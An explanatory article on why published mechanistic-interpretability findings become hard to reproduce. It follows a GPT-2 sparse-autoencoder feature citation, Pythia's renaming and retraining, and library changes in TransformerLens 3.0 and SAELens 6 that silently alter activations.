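# Reproducing interpretability findings when models, autoencoders and libraries are renamed, retrained or updated

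## What does a published interpretability finding depend on?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network. It usually focuses on language models, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. Researchers look for internal quantities that correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic, a grammatical distinction or a tendency to refuse requests, and test whether changing those quantities changes what the model does. Much of this work depends on shared files. One group trains an analysis tool on a public model and releases it, and other groups download the tool and publish findings about the quantities it identifies.

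Papers often report an interpretability finding as a short citation made up of a model's name, a tool's name and a number. The files and programs behind those names can change after publication, so someone who follows the citation a year later may get an error or a different result. Worse, they may get a plausible result about a different object, with no warning that it has changed.

### Activations and sparse autoencoders

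A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and its activations are the numbers it computes with those weights for a particular text. Much research on transformers, the design behind most current language models, concerns the activations of the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. After a given layer, the stream equals the token's initial embedding plus everything that the attention and MLP blocks (the two kinds of component in a layer) have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). In GPT-2 small, a heavily studied 12-layer OpenAI model, each token's list has 768 entries.

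It would be convenient if each entry had a meaning of its own. Mostly they don't; a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, under which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap a little. Barez and colleagues are careful to call this a hypothesis and not an established fact. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to recover the directions. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. For an activation x, the classic version computes

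f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a learned offset b_dec from x, multiplies by the matrix W_enc, adds a bias b_enc and applies ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The result, f, is a long list of mostly zeros. The decoder in the second line multiplies each nonzero entry of f by the matching column of W_dec, adds up the results and puts the offset back. This gives x̂, an approximation to x. A feature is a column of W_dec together with the encoder row and bias that determine when the feature is active, and its index is its position in f. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the size of the entries of f, and the penalty keeps most of them at zero.

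Newer designs change the step that produces the zeros. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries for each token and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, leaves values above it unchanged, and sets the rest to zero. A BatchTopK SAE shares a budget of active features across a batch of tokens during training. SAELens, a library for training and loading SAEs, saves BatchTopK SAEs as JumpReLU ones, according to the *Training Sparse Autoencoders* part of its manual, so the architecture in a paper's methods section may not match the one in the file.

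Two numbers give a rough first measure of an SAE's quality. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. Spliced loss is the model's next-token prediction loss when x̂ replaces x as the model runs, and the closer it is to the ordinary loss, the less information the SAE has lost. In February 2024 Joseph Bloom released twelve SAEs for GPT-2 small, one per layer, each with 24,576 features. His release post, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, reports that the layer-8 SAE has an L0 of 65.47, or about 0.27% of its features, and a spliced loss of 3.45, compared with 3.3 for the unmodified model.

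The two equations don't fix the order of the features. Shuffling the rows of W_enc, the entries of b_enc and the columns of W_dec in the same way changes the feature indices but leaves x̂ unchanged. The equations don't fix the features' scale either. Doubling one encoder row and its bias while halving the matching decoder column also leaves x̂ unchanged, but it doubles that feature's activations. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that researchers who compare SAEs therefore need to record how each one normalises its decoder.

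### One citation taken apart

A researcher might cite a feature as "release `gpt2-small-res-jb`, SAE ID `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre`, feature 18262". *SAELens Training* (Bloom and Chanin, 2024) uses this release and SAE ID in its example of loading an SAE. The release is a collection of twelve SAEs ("res" for residual stream, "jb" for Joseph Bloom), and the SAE ID identifies one of them. Here the SAE ID is also the name of a hook point, a place in the model where a library reads or changes activations. This hook point is the residual stream as it enters block 8, counting blocks from zero.

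A comment in the example code warns that the ID "won't always be a hook point". For example, Neuronpedia's *gpt2-small · 8-res_fs768-jb* describes one of Bloom's later SAEs, which has only 768 features and reads from the same hook point. Its file path ends in `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre_768` to distinguish it. Both SAEs have a feature 500, but they share that number only by coincidence.

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, has its own naming scheme. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder* gives the format as MODEL@LAYER-DESCRIPTION-AUTHOR. Bloom's layer-8 SAE is therefore GPT2-SMALL@8-RES-JB, and the feature's page on the site is at `gpt2-small/8-res-jb/18262`. Neuronpedia groups SAEs that share a method and a type of hook into a set, and groups sets into a release. Its name for Bloom's release differs from the SAELens name by one abbreviation.

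| Place | Name of the collection | Name of the layer-8 SAE |
|---|---|---|
| SAELens | `gpt2-small-res-jb` | `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` |
| Neuronpedia | `gpt2sm-res-jb` (release), RES-JB (set) | GPT2-SMALL@8-RES-JB |
| Hugging Face (file host) | `jbloom/GPT2-Small-SAEs-Reformatted` | folder `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` |

SAELens maps its own names to Hugging Face locations using a registry file included in the library, so the location a release name maps to depends partly on the installed version. If an SAE isn't in the registry, SAELens treats the release as the name of a Hugging Face repository and the SAE ID as a path within it.

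### The chain behind a claim

Suppose a paper states that feature 18262 responds to text about programming. That conclusion depends on the model weights, the library and hook point, the loader, the SAE weights, the feature index, the label, and the evaluation data. Any of these can change while the citation stays the same.

The citation gives the model as "gpt2-small", a name that a library has to match to stored weights. Whoever controls the storage can replace those weights, and the code will load the replacements unless it specifies a fixed version by its commit hash. This risk is small for a model as old as GPT-2 and larger for one whose developer still issues updates. The change can go unnoticed because an SAE will run without an error on any activations of the right width, even those of a model it wasn't trained on.

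The same weights can produce different activations, depending on how a library loads them. By default, TransformerLens, the library that defines the hook names above, applies weight processing that preserves the model's predictions but changes its internal activations. SAELens' *Usage Guide* warns that this default "may break your SAE", since most SAEs are trained on the unprocessed activations. Hook names can also cause errors. Hugging Face's own library labels a block by its output, so the stream entering block 8 is the output of `transformer.h.7`. A reader who attaches the SAE to `transformer.h.8` gets activations of the right shape from one layer too late.

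The loader, the code that turns stored files into a working SAE, must also apply the right equations. Some SAEs subtract b_dec in the encoder and others don't, and a setting in the configuration file records which. A loader that ignores this setting shifts every feature's input by a constant, W_enc b_dec, and raises no error. Other SAEs require the user to rescale activations to a standard average size first.

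Bloom put the SAE weights on Hugging Face twice. *GPT2 Small SAEs* describes the original upload, and *GPT2-Small-SAEs-Reformatted* provides the weights again "such that loading won't require old code". The numbers presumably stayed the same, but a citation would not show whether they had changed. A description in words may not identify the SAE either. Hugging Face also has a configuration file for a different SAE with the same model, hook point, dataset, context length and number of features, but which, unlike Bloom's, skips the b_dec subtraction. "The 24,576-feature SAE on the layer-8 residual stream of GPT-2 small" fits both. The training recipe is not enough to reproduce the SAE. After the release, Bloom discovered a bug in his code for ghost gradients, a method for reviving features that never activate, and version 6 of SAELens dropped the option. Even a faithful rerun of the recipe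 with a new random seed can yield substantially different features.

A feature index refers to the same feature only while the SAE weights stay the same. It is close to useless unless the SAE release is also named, because one model can have several. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* lists six, two of them from OpenAI.

Labels are much less firm. They are not part of the SAE; a language model writes them after reading examples of text that activate the feature, and anybody can request a new one. For feature 18262, Neuronpedia has "words related to technology and programming", by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and "verbs and proper nouns that indicate existence or identity", by GPT-4o mini, with an average score of 49. Neither label mentions that the ten output tokens the feature promotes most all begin with the letter b. The labels for Neuronpedia's feature 2995 fit better. Both describe code or structured text,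 one has a score of 89, and the tokens the feature promotes are mostly closing braces. Lamsiyah and colleagues class a label that rests only on selected activating examples as weak evidence of what a feature means. For stronger evidence, they want the description to predict activity on unseen text, including near misses chosen to defeat it. If the imagined paper's claim about programming came from the first label for feature 18262, it would have very little support.

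A finding depends on which texts it was evaluated on, how long they were and which tokens were counted. The activity statistics on Neuronpedia come from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, all web text, and feature 18262 is active on 0.332% of those tokens. That figure could be very different on source code or Italian. Even L0 depends on which tokens are counted, and one example in the SAELens guide averages over every token while another leaves out the first token of the text.

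The conclusion, finally, depends on how the experimenter intervened. A common test is to switch a feature off and see what changes. If the experimenter feeds the edited reconstruction back into the model, the model also loses whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and the measured effect mixes the two. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the alternative, which in the notation used here is

x′ = x + W_dec(f′ − f)

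where f′ is the edited list of feature activations. This changes only the chosen feature's contribution and keeps the reconstruction error in place. SAELens supports both methods. "Switching off feature 18262 changed the output" could describe either experiment, and the size of the change may differ a lot between them.

### Rerun, re-measurement and replication

People who try to repeat a finding hold different parts of the chain fixed, and what they learn depends on which parts.

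A rerun uses the same code and the same artifact (the released file or files that the finding depends on). A successful rerun shows that the published files produce the published number, but not that the code measures the right thing, because rerunning the code repeats any bugs in it. A failed rerun usually indicates a problem with the setup, such as a missing package or an unrecorded setting, and doesn't show whether the claim is true. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which presents an automated evaluator of interpretability research called MechEvalAgent, found that such failures are common and that their causes include missing packages and mismatched programming interfaces.

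A re-measurement runs independent code on the same artifact. If the numbers agree, the result comes from the artifact rather than from one person's script. A disagreement means that the two programs differ, but the numbers alone can't show which one is wrong. A similar problem arose when MechEvalAgent repeated a study of how a model predicts acronyms. It found an overlapping circuit, but its correlation was 0.72 instead of the reported 0.66, and the discrepancy appeared in all three runs. Chance would probably have scattered the results, so a difference in procedure is the more likely cause.

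Replication tests a finding on a different artifact, which may be an SAE trained from another seed, another group's SAE, or another model. Success here is the most valuable because it shows that the finding isn't peculiar to one set of files. Failure is the hardest outcome to interpret. The original claim may be false, or true only of its own SAE. The new SAE may have split the old feature into several. Or the replicator may have picked the wrong counterpart, because feature indices do not carry over between SAEs and someone has to judge which new feature matches the old one.

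The kind of repetition needed depends on the claim. Repeating the measurement can settle whether "Feature 18262 promotes tokens beginning with b", because that claim is about one SAE file and one model. No number of reruns on Bloom's SAE will establish that "GPT-2 small has a feature for words beginning with b", since that claim is about the model itself.

### Probes, steering vectors and circuits

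Other kinds of finding lack some of these dependencies or have different ones in their place. A probe is a classifier trained on activations to detect one chosen concept. It needs no feature index or automatic label, but it depends heavily on the labelled examples used to train it. A steering vector is a direction that an experimenter adds to the activations to change the model's behaviour in a particular way. The result depends on the layer, the multiplier and the prompts used to produce the vector.

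A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computation whose parts jointly contribute to some behaviour. If the parts are attention heads, the finding doesn't depend on an SAE, and the head numbers refer directly to the model's weights, which makes the citation more robust. If the parts are SAE features, the finding inherits every dependency of each feature. In both cases, it also depends on the method used to discover the circuit, which appears to be a weak point. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that conclusions about circuits flipped at a rate of 0.73 across defensible analysis choices. The choice of metric was the largest single cause, but standardising it reduced the rate by only 0.14.

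## What goes wrong when a model, release or library is renamed?

A citation like the one for feature 18262 works only while its names still lead to the same files, and that can change quickly. The research group EleutherAI built Pythia, a family of open language models, with interpretability research in mind and documented most of what it changed. Even so, within five months of the first uploads, it had renamed every model, replaced one and retrained the whole family.

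### Pythia's new names and new weights

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes sixteen models in eight sizes. EleutherAI trained one model of each size on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and another on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates ("deduped"). It published 154 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) for each model. Researchers still use the suite. For example, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studies circuits in five of the models trained on the full Pile.

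On 20 January 2023 EleutherAI renamed the models after their total number of parameters. The total includes the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, and the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activations into predictions. The current model card (the description page on Hugging Face), EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M*, gives the conversion:

| Old name | Current name | Total parameters | Without embedding and unembedding |
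|---|---|---|---|
| 19M | 70M | 70,426,624 | 18,915,328 |
| 125M | 160M | 162,322,944 | 85,056,000 |
| 350M | 410M | 405,334,016 | 302,311,424 |
| 800M | 1B | 1,011,781,632 | 805,736,448 |
| 1.3B | 1.4B | 1,414,647,808 | 1,208,602,624 |
| 2.7B | 2.8B | 2,775,208,960 | 2,517,652,480 |
| 6.7B | 6.9B | 6,857,302,016 | 6,444,163,072 |
| 13B | 12B | 11,846,072,320 | 11,327,027,200 |

The old Pythia names follow no single rule. "19M" and "800M" are parameter counts that exclude both the embedding and unembedding matrices. Five of the others are close to a count that includes just one of them (123.7 million for the "125M" model). "13B" fits neither rule, since the largest model has fewer than 12 billion parameters in total. Readers can't calculate the new name from the old one, so they need the table. But no label appears in both columns, so "Pythia-800M" can only be an old name.

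In January EleutherAI also discovered that a typo had made one model smaller than intended, and replaced the model. The copy of the group's README kept by the software index Ecosyste.ms doesn't identify it. In an earlier copy, EleutherAI's *Pythia*, the latest entry is from April 2023, and the January entry mentions the renaming but not the replacement. EleutherAI seems to have added the replacement later, so anyone who checked the changelog in spring 2023 would have concluded that only the names had changed in January.

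Then EleutherAI retrained the suite to remove inconsistencies between the sizes. On 31 March 2023 it overwrote the public models with the new ones and kept the old ones available with "v0" in their names. The paper, the model card and the README between them list these changes:

- **Batch size**, the amount of text behind each update to the weights. The 160M, 410M and 1.4B models had used 4 million tokens and the others 2 million. All of them now use 2 million.
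- **Learning-rate schedule.** The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, had fallen to zero by the end of training in the 6.9B and 12B models, and to a tenth of its starting value in the rest. It now falls to a tenth of its maximum in all of them.
- **Checkpoints.** EleutherAI added eleven early ones: the untrained starting weights, and steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512.
- **Attention code.** The new runs use Flash Attention, a faster way to compute attention.
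- **Number format.** The new 1B model uses the 16-bit format bf16, because with another 16-bit format, fp16, sudden jumps in the loss ruined the model late in training.

This time, the weights changed but kept the same names. `EleutherAI/pythia-1b` referred to one set of weights on 30 March and another on 1 April, with the same number of layers and the same width. Biderman and colleagues promise version numbers for any further fixes, and EleutherAI has since put the random seed into the names of its extra training runs, as in `pythia-160m-seed7`. Neither measure shows which weights were used in a paper from early 2023 that mentions only "Pythia-1B".

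### What equal benchmark scores leave open

EleutherAI found no difference in benchmark performance between the two versions. Biderman and colleagues also reran every analysis in their paper on the new models to confirm that the findings held. But those analyses, which covered gender bias, memorised text and the effect of term frequency in the training data, all measured the models' outputs.

Models with different internals can produce identical outputs. The 70M model's residual stream has 512 entries per token. If someone shuffles those entries in one fixed way and reorders all the weights that read from or write to the stream to match, every prediction and benchmark score stays the same. But an SAE or probe trained before the shuffle now reads the wrong entries, so its output is meaningless. Retraining differs from this shuffle, and two runs that begin from the same starting weights may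 end up much closer together than the original and shuffled models, but benchmark scores can't show how close.

Scores are also too coarse to show that two models have the same features. On WSC, a test of what a pronoun refers to, Biderman and colleagues report the same score, 0.365, for five of the eight models trained on the full Pile. The five range from the 70M model, with 6 layers, to the 6.9B model, with 32. They probably give the same answer to nearly every question.

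EleutherAI also found some direct evidence of a change. In the April 2023 README, it said that Flash Attention seemed to have affected the range of the models' output values in some cases, and that it was still investigating. The current model card mentions Flash Attention without this remark. If the range of the internal activations also shifted, SAE features would switch on and off at the wrong points, because the SAE's biases and thresholds are fixed.

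### Finding "Pythia-800M"

Suppose a reader wants to rerun an early paper's experiment with a probe trained on "Pythia-800M". The conversion table gives the model's current name as Pythia-1B. A reader who searches for the old name instead may find *py800m*, a test repository by rexwang8 that contains extra files from GPT-NeoX-20B.

The reader then has to identify the training data. There are two 1B models with the same shape, one trained on the full Pile and one on the deduplicated copy. If the paper doesn't specify which it used, the reader can only try both.

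The reader then has to identify the version. An old name suggests that the authors downloaded the model before 20 January 2023, and so before the retraining, which makes `EleutherAI/pythia-1b-v0` the right repository. Its commit history, EleutherAI's *pythia-1b-v0* (2022), supports this. EleutherAI uploaded files on 1 November 2022 and made no further commits until it added a model card in February 2023, so the model it replaced in January was evidently a different one. The old name is strong evidence but not proof, because EleutherAI warns that old names may survive by accident in some documentation, and an author could have used one out of habit. Loading `pythia-1b` by mistake produces no error, because both versions have 2,048 entries per token and the paper's probe fits either.

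The model card is of limited help in telling the original Pythia weights from the retrained ones. The v0 card is headed "Pythia-1B" (Hugging Face, *Pythia-1B*). The "-v0" in the address and a `pythia_v0` tag identify the old weights. EleutherAI added the tag on 29 March 2023, according to the card's history (EleutherAI, *pythia-1b-v0*, 2023). Batch sizes are not a reliable guide either, because the retrained model's first card on Hugging Face still listed 4 million tokens for three of the model sizes in its table, while its changelog gave 2 million for all of them. Parameter counts are the same in both versions, and the count shown on Hugging Face can be misleading. Its automatic count for the 70M model is 95.6 million, apparently because it includes a stored 2,048-by-2,048 attention mask for each of the six layers.

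Copying a model card's sample code can still load the wrong model without raising an error. EleutherAI's v0 card for the smallest model, also titled *Pythia-70M*, has sample code that loads `pythia-70m-deduped` at revision `step3000`. That checkpoint is from a retrained model, trained on the deduplicated data, and is only 2% of the way through training.

Reproducing an experiment on a partly trained model also requires checking whether the paper gives the true training step or the number in the checkpoint's name. For the 800M model the two are the same, since both versions used batches of 2 million tokens. For the v0 models with 160M, 410M and 1.4B parameters, EleutherAI doubled the step numbers in the checkpoint names so that the same label always means the same amount of training text. The checkpoint `step1000` of `pythia-1.4b-v0`, for example, comes from step 500. If a paper on one of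 these models gives the true step as 10,000, the checkpoint named `step10000` was trained on only half as much text as the paper's model.

The best final test is to compare the result with a number in the paper, such as the probe's accuracy. Benchmark scores are a poor substitute because the README says the published scores may not be reproducible with current evaluation code, and it has the placeholder "to-do" where it should name the version used. A file checksum might also fail for the right model, because the same weights can be stored in different file formats. EleutherAI's *pythia-1b-v0* repository, for example, now also holds the weights in a newer format, added by a conversion bot.

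### Redirects, aliases and shim packages

Most renames come with some arrangement to keep the old name working. These arrangements differ in who maintains them and what happens when they end.

When someone renames a repository on Hugging Face, the site redirects the old name to the new one until somebody creates another repository under the old name. EleutherAI seems to have moved the original Pythia repositories to "-v0" names, since their histories go back to 2022. It then gave the retrained models the old names. In September 2024, the address of the original 19M model led to `pythia-70m-v0`, so a link from December 2022, which uses that oldest name, leads to the weights its author used. A link from February 2023 leads to the retrained weights instead, because the name it uses was later reused.

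TransformerLens, the library behind the hook names in the previous section, replaced many of its names in version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026. In *TransformerLens 3.0* (2026), Larson, the library's primary maintainer, explains that every component now has hook points named `hook_in` and `hook_out`, so `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` has become `blocks.0.hook_in`. The old names still work as aliases because a layer of code in the library translates them. The new loading system, TransformerBridge, also accepts old short model names, such as `gpt2`, but gives a warning. The preferred form is the full Hugging Face name, `openai-community/gpt2`.

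The short model-name aliases will stop working in the next major version. Larson expects the old hook names to keep working throughout 3.x, but says they take a lot of work to maintain and lists their removal as a candidate for 4.0. According to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*, the next major version will also remove the old loading class, HookedTransformer, but Larson describes this as an intention that the project has yet to make official. Larson took over as primary maintainer only in February 2026, when the previous one needed to step back, so how long old names keep working may depend on how much time a few people have.

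Released SAEs have a stake in this, too. If TransformerLens drops the alias, the SAE ID `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` can still identify the right SAE in SAELens, but it will no longer name a place in the model unless SAELens does the translation itself. (Whether the hook point still gives the same numbers is a separate problem, because version 3.0 also changed the default weight processing.)

An alias can also translate a name correctly but load the wrong weights. If a library maps "pythia-800m" to "pythia-1b", the mapping matches EleutherAI's conversion table. But since 31 March 2023, the alias has loaded the retrained model instead of the one used in early papers.

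A shim package is a nearly empty package that keeps an old package name working. For example, `lm-saes`, a Python package for SAE research, was renamed `llamascopium` by its developers. According to PyPI's *lm-saes* (2026), the old name now holds a 1.8 kB installable file that depends on `llamascopium` and re-exports everything in it. Installing `lm-saes` therefore also installs `llamascopium`, and old import statements should still work.

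Researchers often record exact package versions so that others can recreate their setup, but this may not be enough when the package is a shim. A line such as `lm-saes==2.0.0b34` fixes only the version of the shim, which contains almost no code. Unless the shim requires one exact version of `llamascopium`, the same line can install different code later. The developers also have to keep the shim on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. If they delete it, installation fails, and another user can register the name for an unrelated or malicious package.

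### Errors and silent substitutions

Renaming produces an error when the old name no longer refers to anything. TransformerLens 3.0 removed the function `cache_all`, and its new loading system has no `n_ctx` or `first_n_layers` setting, so old code that uses them will fail. Such errors sometimes take hours to fix, but they don't put a false number into a paper. Mismatched shapes also produce an error, for example when an SAE takes 768 entries per token and the replacement model supplies 1,024. Deprecation warnings are less reliable than errors, since people tend to ignore them or switch them off.

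The dangerous case is when an old name loads a different object of the expected shape. This happened to a published interpretability tool when Pythia was retrained. A tuned lens is a set of small learned maps, one per layer, that turn a model's intermediate activations into next-token predictions. The demonstration app in AlignmentResearch's *tuned-lens* loaded the model `pythia-410m-deduped` and a lens of the same name. After 31 March 2023, the model name loaded the new weights, but the lens was still fitted to the old ones. The two fit together without an error, so the app could have kept drawing plausible charts.

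In *pythia-rename*, levmckinney proposed a simple fix that added "-v0" to the names of the lenses for seven Pythia models, left their contents unchanged, and pointed the app at the v0 weights. As a side effect, other people's code now fails with an error if it uses a lens's old name. That is an improvement, because users at least learn that the lens doesn't match the current model.

Renaming hook points can also cause silent failures. TransformerLens lets a researcher choose hook points by exact name or with a function that tests each name, for example by checking whether it ends in `hook_resid_pre`. Once the old names are removed, using one as an exact name produces an error, but a function that looks for one finds no match and the model runs unchanged. In an experiment meant to switch a feature off, the unchanged output would look like strong evidence that the feature has no effect.

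Citing a commit hash means that many substitutions cause an error instead of going unnoticed. The repository histories suggest that EleutherAI created new repositories for the retrained models. If so, a script that requested `pythia-1b` at a hash from 2022 would have stopped working after the overwrite, because the new repository doesn't contain that commit. A script that requested the branch `step143000` would have kept running and loaded the retrained model, because both versions have a branch with that name.

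## Can a library update change a result when no weights have changed?

A library update can change a result even when the weights stay the same, because a commit hash fixes the stored weights but not the code that loads them. Both libraries behind the example citation have changed that code recently, SAELens in version 6 (July 2025) and TransformerLens in version 3.0 (April 2026). Most of the changes raise an error or a warning, but a few alter the numbers without either, usually because someone has adapted an old script to the new version and missed a setting.

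### How weight processing works

In GPT-2, each attention or MLP block normalises the residual stream before reading it, using a method called LayerNorm. For an activation x, LayerNorm computes

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − m) / s + β

where m is the mean of x's entries, s is their standard deviation, γ and β are learned lists of numbers, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. (Real code adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The block then multiplies the result by a matrix W and adds a bias b.

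TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* lists the steps that the library can apply to a model's weights. The first folds LayerNorm's scale γ and shift β into the weights W and bias b of the layer that follows. Scaling the normalised activation by γ and then multiplying by W gives the same answer as multiplying by a W whose columns have already been scaled by γ. Wβ is a constant, so the library adds it to b. After this, LayerNorm only subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Folding leaves the residual stream the same but changes LayerNorm's output, so it affects any tool that reads activations there.

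The second step centres the weights that write to the residual stream. The library subtracts the mean of each column of an output matrix from that column, so the entries of each block's output sum to zero. It does the same for the embeddings and biases, so a stream vector x becomes x − m, where m is the mean of x's entries. LayerNorm would have subtracted m anyway, so every later block computes what it did before. But an SAE that reads the stream directly gets a different input at almost every token.

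The third step centres the unembedding, which has one row per vocabulary token and produces one score, or logit, for each. Subtracting the average row from every row shifts all the logits at a given position by the same amount. This leaves the probabilities unchanged because they depend only on differences between logits. The fourth step moves the biases on attention's value vectors into the block's output bias. This is possible because an attention head takes a weighted average of the value vectors, with weights that sum to one, so a bias shared by all of them passes through the average unchanged.

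| Step | Activations that change | Predictions stay the same if |
|---|---|---|
| Fold LayerNorm | The normalised input to each block | The normalisation feeds only the layer that absorbs γ and β |
| Centre the writing weights | The residual stream and each block's contribution to it | The model uses LayerNorm to read the stream |
| Centre the unembedding | The logits, all by the same amount | The model doesn't cap its logits |
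| Fold the value biases | The value vectors and each head's average of them | The attention weights sum to one |

Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the entries without subtracting their mean. Folding still works for these models, but centring the writing weights would change their predictions, because the mean affects what the next block receives. BERT-style models don't meet the condition in the first row, because they normalise after each block and the normalised result continues along the residual stream as well as into the next layer. Gemma 2 doesn't meet the condition in the third row, because it applies a nonlinear function to its logits before computing probabilities, and a uniform shift in the logits is no longer uniform afterwards.

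All of this assumes exact arithmetic. In practice, the processed model differs from the original by rounding error, which is usually negligible. Mixture-of-experts models are an exception because they send each token through a few of several parallel MLPs, and a tiny difference can change which ones. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that, in half precision, the logit error for one such model, Mixtral, has a standard deviation of about 0.002. It recommends skipping weight processing or using a more precise number format.

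### A feature that disappears

The activation (3, 1, 2) has mean 2, so centring turns it into (1, −1, 0). LayerNorm gives the same output for both, (1.22, −1.22, 0) before γ and β are applied, so the rest of the model computes the same thing.

Now take an SAE feature with encoder weights (1, 1, 0) and bias −1, and leave b_dec at zero. Its activation is

raw: ReLU(3 + 1 − 1) = 3

centred: ReLU(1 − 1 − 1) = 0

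The feature is strongly active under one convention and inactive under the other, even though the model's predictions are the same. In general, centring lowers a feature's input by m times the sum of its encoder weights, which here is 2 × 2 = 4. A feature whose encoder weights sum to zero is unaffected. For other features, the error varies with m from token to token, so no single adjustment to the bias can correct it.

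With RMSNorm, the two activations would no longer be interchangeable, because the next block would receive (1.39, 0.46, 0.93) from the raw one and (1.22, −1.22, 0) from the centred one.

### What TransformerLens 3.0 changed

Before version 3.0, the standard TransformerLens loader was `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained`, which by default folded LayerNorm and centred both the writing weights and the unembedding weights. The new loader, TransformerBridge, keeps the weights as Hugging Face stores them. A script that needs the old behaviour must call `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading. The TransformerLens migration guide calls the new default the biggest behavioural change in the release.

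Upgrading the library doesn't by itself change an old script's activations, because HookedTransformer still works throughout 3.x and still processes weights by default. But the activations can change when someone updates the line that loads the model. The guide's first before-and-after example replaces that line without adding the call to compatibility mode, which the full example further down includes. Anyone who copies the short version gets raw activations from a hook point with the same name and shape as before.

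Compatibility mode also combines two unrelated changes, restoring the old hook names and processing the weights. According to the page on compatibility mode, the old names register only after the mode is enabled, although the migration guide shows `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` working on a newly loaded model. A researcher who enables the mode only to get the old names back also gets processed weights, unless they set `no_processing=True`, which adds the names and leaves the weights unchanged.

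The call modifies the weights in place, and undoing it requires reloading the model. TransformerLens also warns against making the call twice. People run notebook cells out of order, so the same code can save raw activations one day and centred ones the next, and the saved file may not show which it contains.

Neither default suits every analysis. TransformerLens recommends compatibility mode for direct logit attribution, which multiplies one component's contribution to the residual stream by the unembedding to find out which tokens it favours. This product is correct when γ has been folded into the weights, but it leaves γ out when the weights are raw. For SAEs, however, the SAELens training manual says it is often best to turn off the centring of writing weights. The new default therefore avoids a mismatch for SAEs trained on raw activations, but introduces one for SAEs trained on centred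 activations.

### Which convention do the GPT-2 SAEs follow?

The documentation for Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs doesn't specify whether they take centred activations as input, though this would be natural to assume because TransformerLens centred activations by default when he released them. The model card he posted on Hugging Face, as jbloom, lists the learning rate, the L1 coefficient (the weight of the sparsity penalty), the number of training tokens and the dataset, but doesn't cover weight processing. The README he added to the reformatted repository is empty.

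That leaves the configuration file, `cfg.json`, which jbloom uploaded beside each set of weights. For an SAE trained with SAELens, this file records the training settings, including `model_from_pretrained_kwargs`, the options that the training run passed to the model loader. If the run used HookedTransformer, an empty entry means that the default processing applied and the activations were centred, not that there was no processing. The loader's name alone doesn't show whether the activations were centred. For example, *sae_lens_final / cfg.json*, which BayesianMonster published for another GPT-2 SAE, gives the model class as `HookedTransformer`, which is compatible with both centred and uncentred activations.

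Bloom's SAEs probably need centred activations, unless a setting in his file switches centring off. If so, the SAELens warning that default loading "may break your SAE" would be wrong for the release used in the library's own loading example. This is an inference from defaults and dates, though, and testing it directly would take little compute.

The SAE's weights may indicate whether it was trained on centred activations. According to the model card, b_dec started at the geometric median of the activations, a kind of central point. The entries of each centred activation average zero, and so do the entries of their geometric median. If the entries of the released b_dec also average close to zero, compared with their typical size, the SAE probably learned from centred activations. This evidence is not conclusive, because training could have moved b_dec. A better test is to load GPT-2 with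 and without centring, run the SAE on the same text, and see which version comes close to the L0 and reconstruction quality that Bloom published.

*GPT2 Small OAI v5 32k resid post SAEs*, a repackaging of OpenAI's SAEs for SAELens, includes an example that loads the model with `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2-small")`. Anyone who switches to the new loader without enabling compatibility mode will give those SAEs a different input from the one the example produced.

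### SAELens version 6

piwheels' *sae-lens* dates version 6.0.0 to 14 July 2025. The change most users would have noticed is harmless. `SAE.from_pretrained` used to return three objects: the SAE, a dictionary of settings, and a record of how often each feature is active. It now returns only the SAE. Code that expects three objects should still run, with a deprecation warning, and the loading instructions on the Hugging Face page for the jbloom repository still use that form. Users who want the other two objects need a different function, which SAELens' migration guide calls `load_from_pretrained_with_cfg_and_sparsity` and its training manual calls `from_pretrained_with_cfg_and_sparsity`.

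The changes to training have larger consequences. Besides ghost gradients, SAELens removed many training options, including the choice of starting points for b_dec and the decoder, and two ways of normalising the loss and the decoder. Bloom's recipe used ghost gradients and started b_dec at the geometric median. Version 6 always starts b_dec at zero, so his recipe can't be rerun on it without adding code. His L1 coefficient of 0.00008 may not carry over either, because its effect depends on how the code scales the rest of the loss. The sample script for version 6 uses a coefficient of 5, though for a different model and with rescaled activations.

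Changed defaults are harder to spot than a missing option, which gives people a reason to look. Version 6 raised the default starting threshold for JumpReLU SAEs from 0.001 to 0.01 and the default bandwidth from 0.001 to 0.05.

Moving a JumpReLU threshold slightly almost never changes the output for a given activation, because few activations are that close to the threshold. The ordinary gradient is therefore zero, so training uses a substitute, calculated as if the jump were spread over a narrow window around the threshold. The bandwidth is the width of that window, and only values inside it move the threshold during training. Under the old defaults, the window at the start of training runs from 0.0005 to 0.0015. Under the new ones it runs from −0.015 to 0.035, fifty times as wide, so far more values affect the threshold. SAELens made the change so that JumpReLU SAEs would respond better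 during training.

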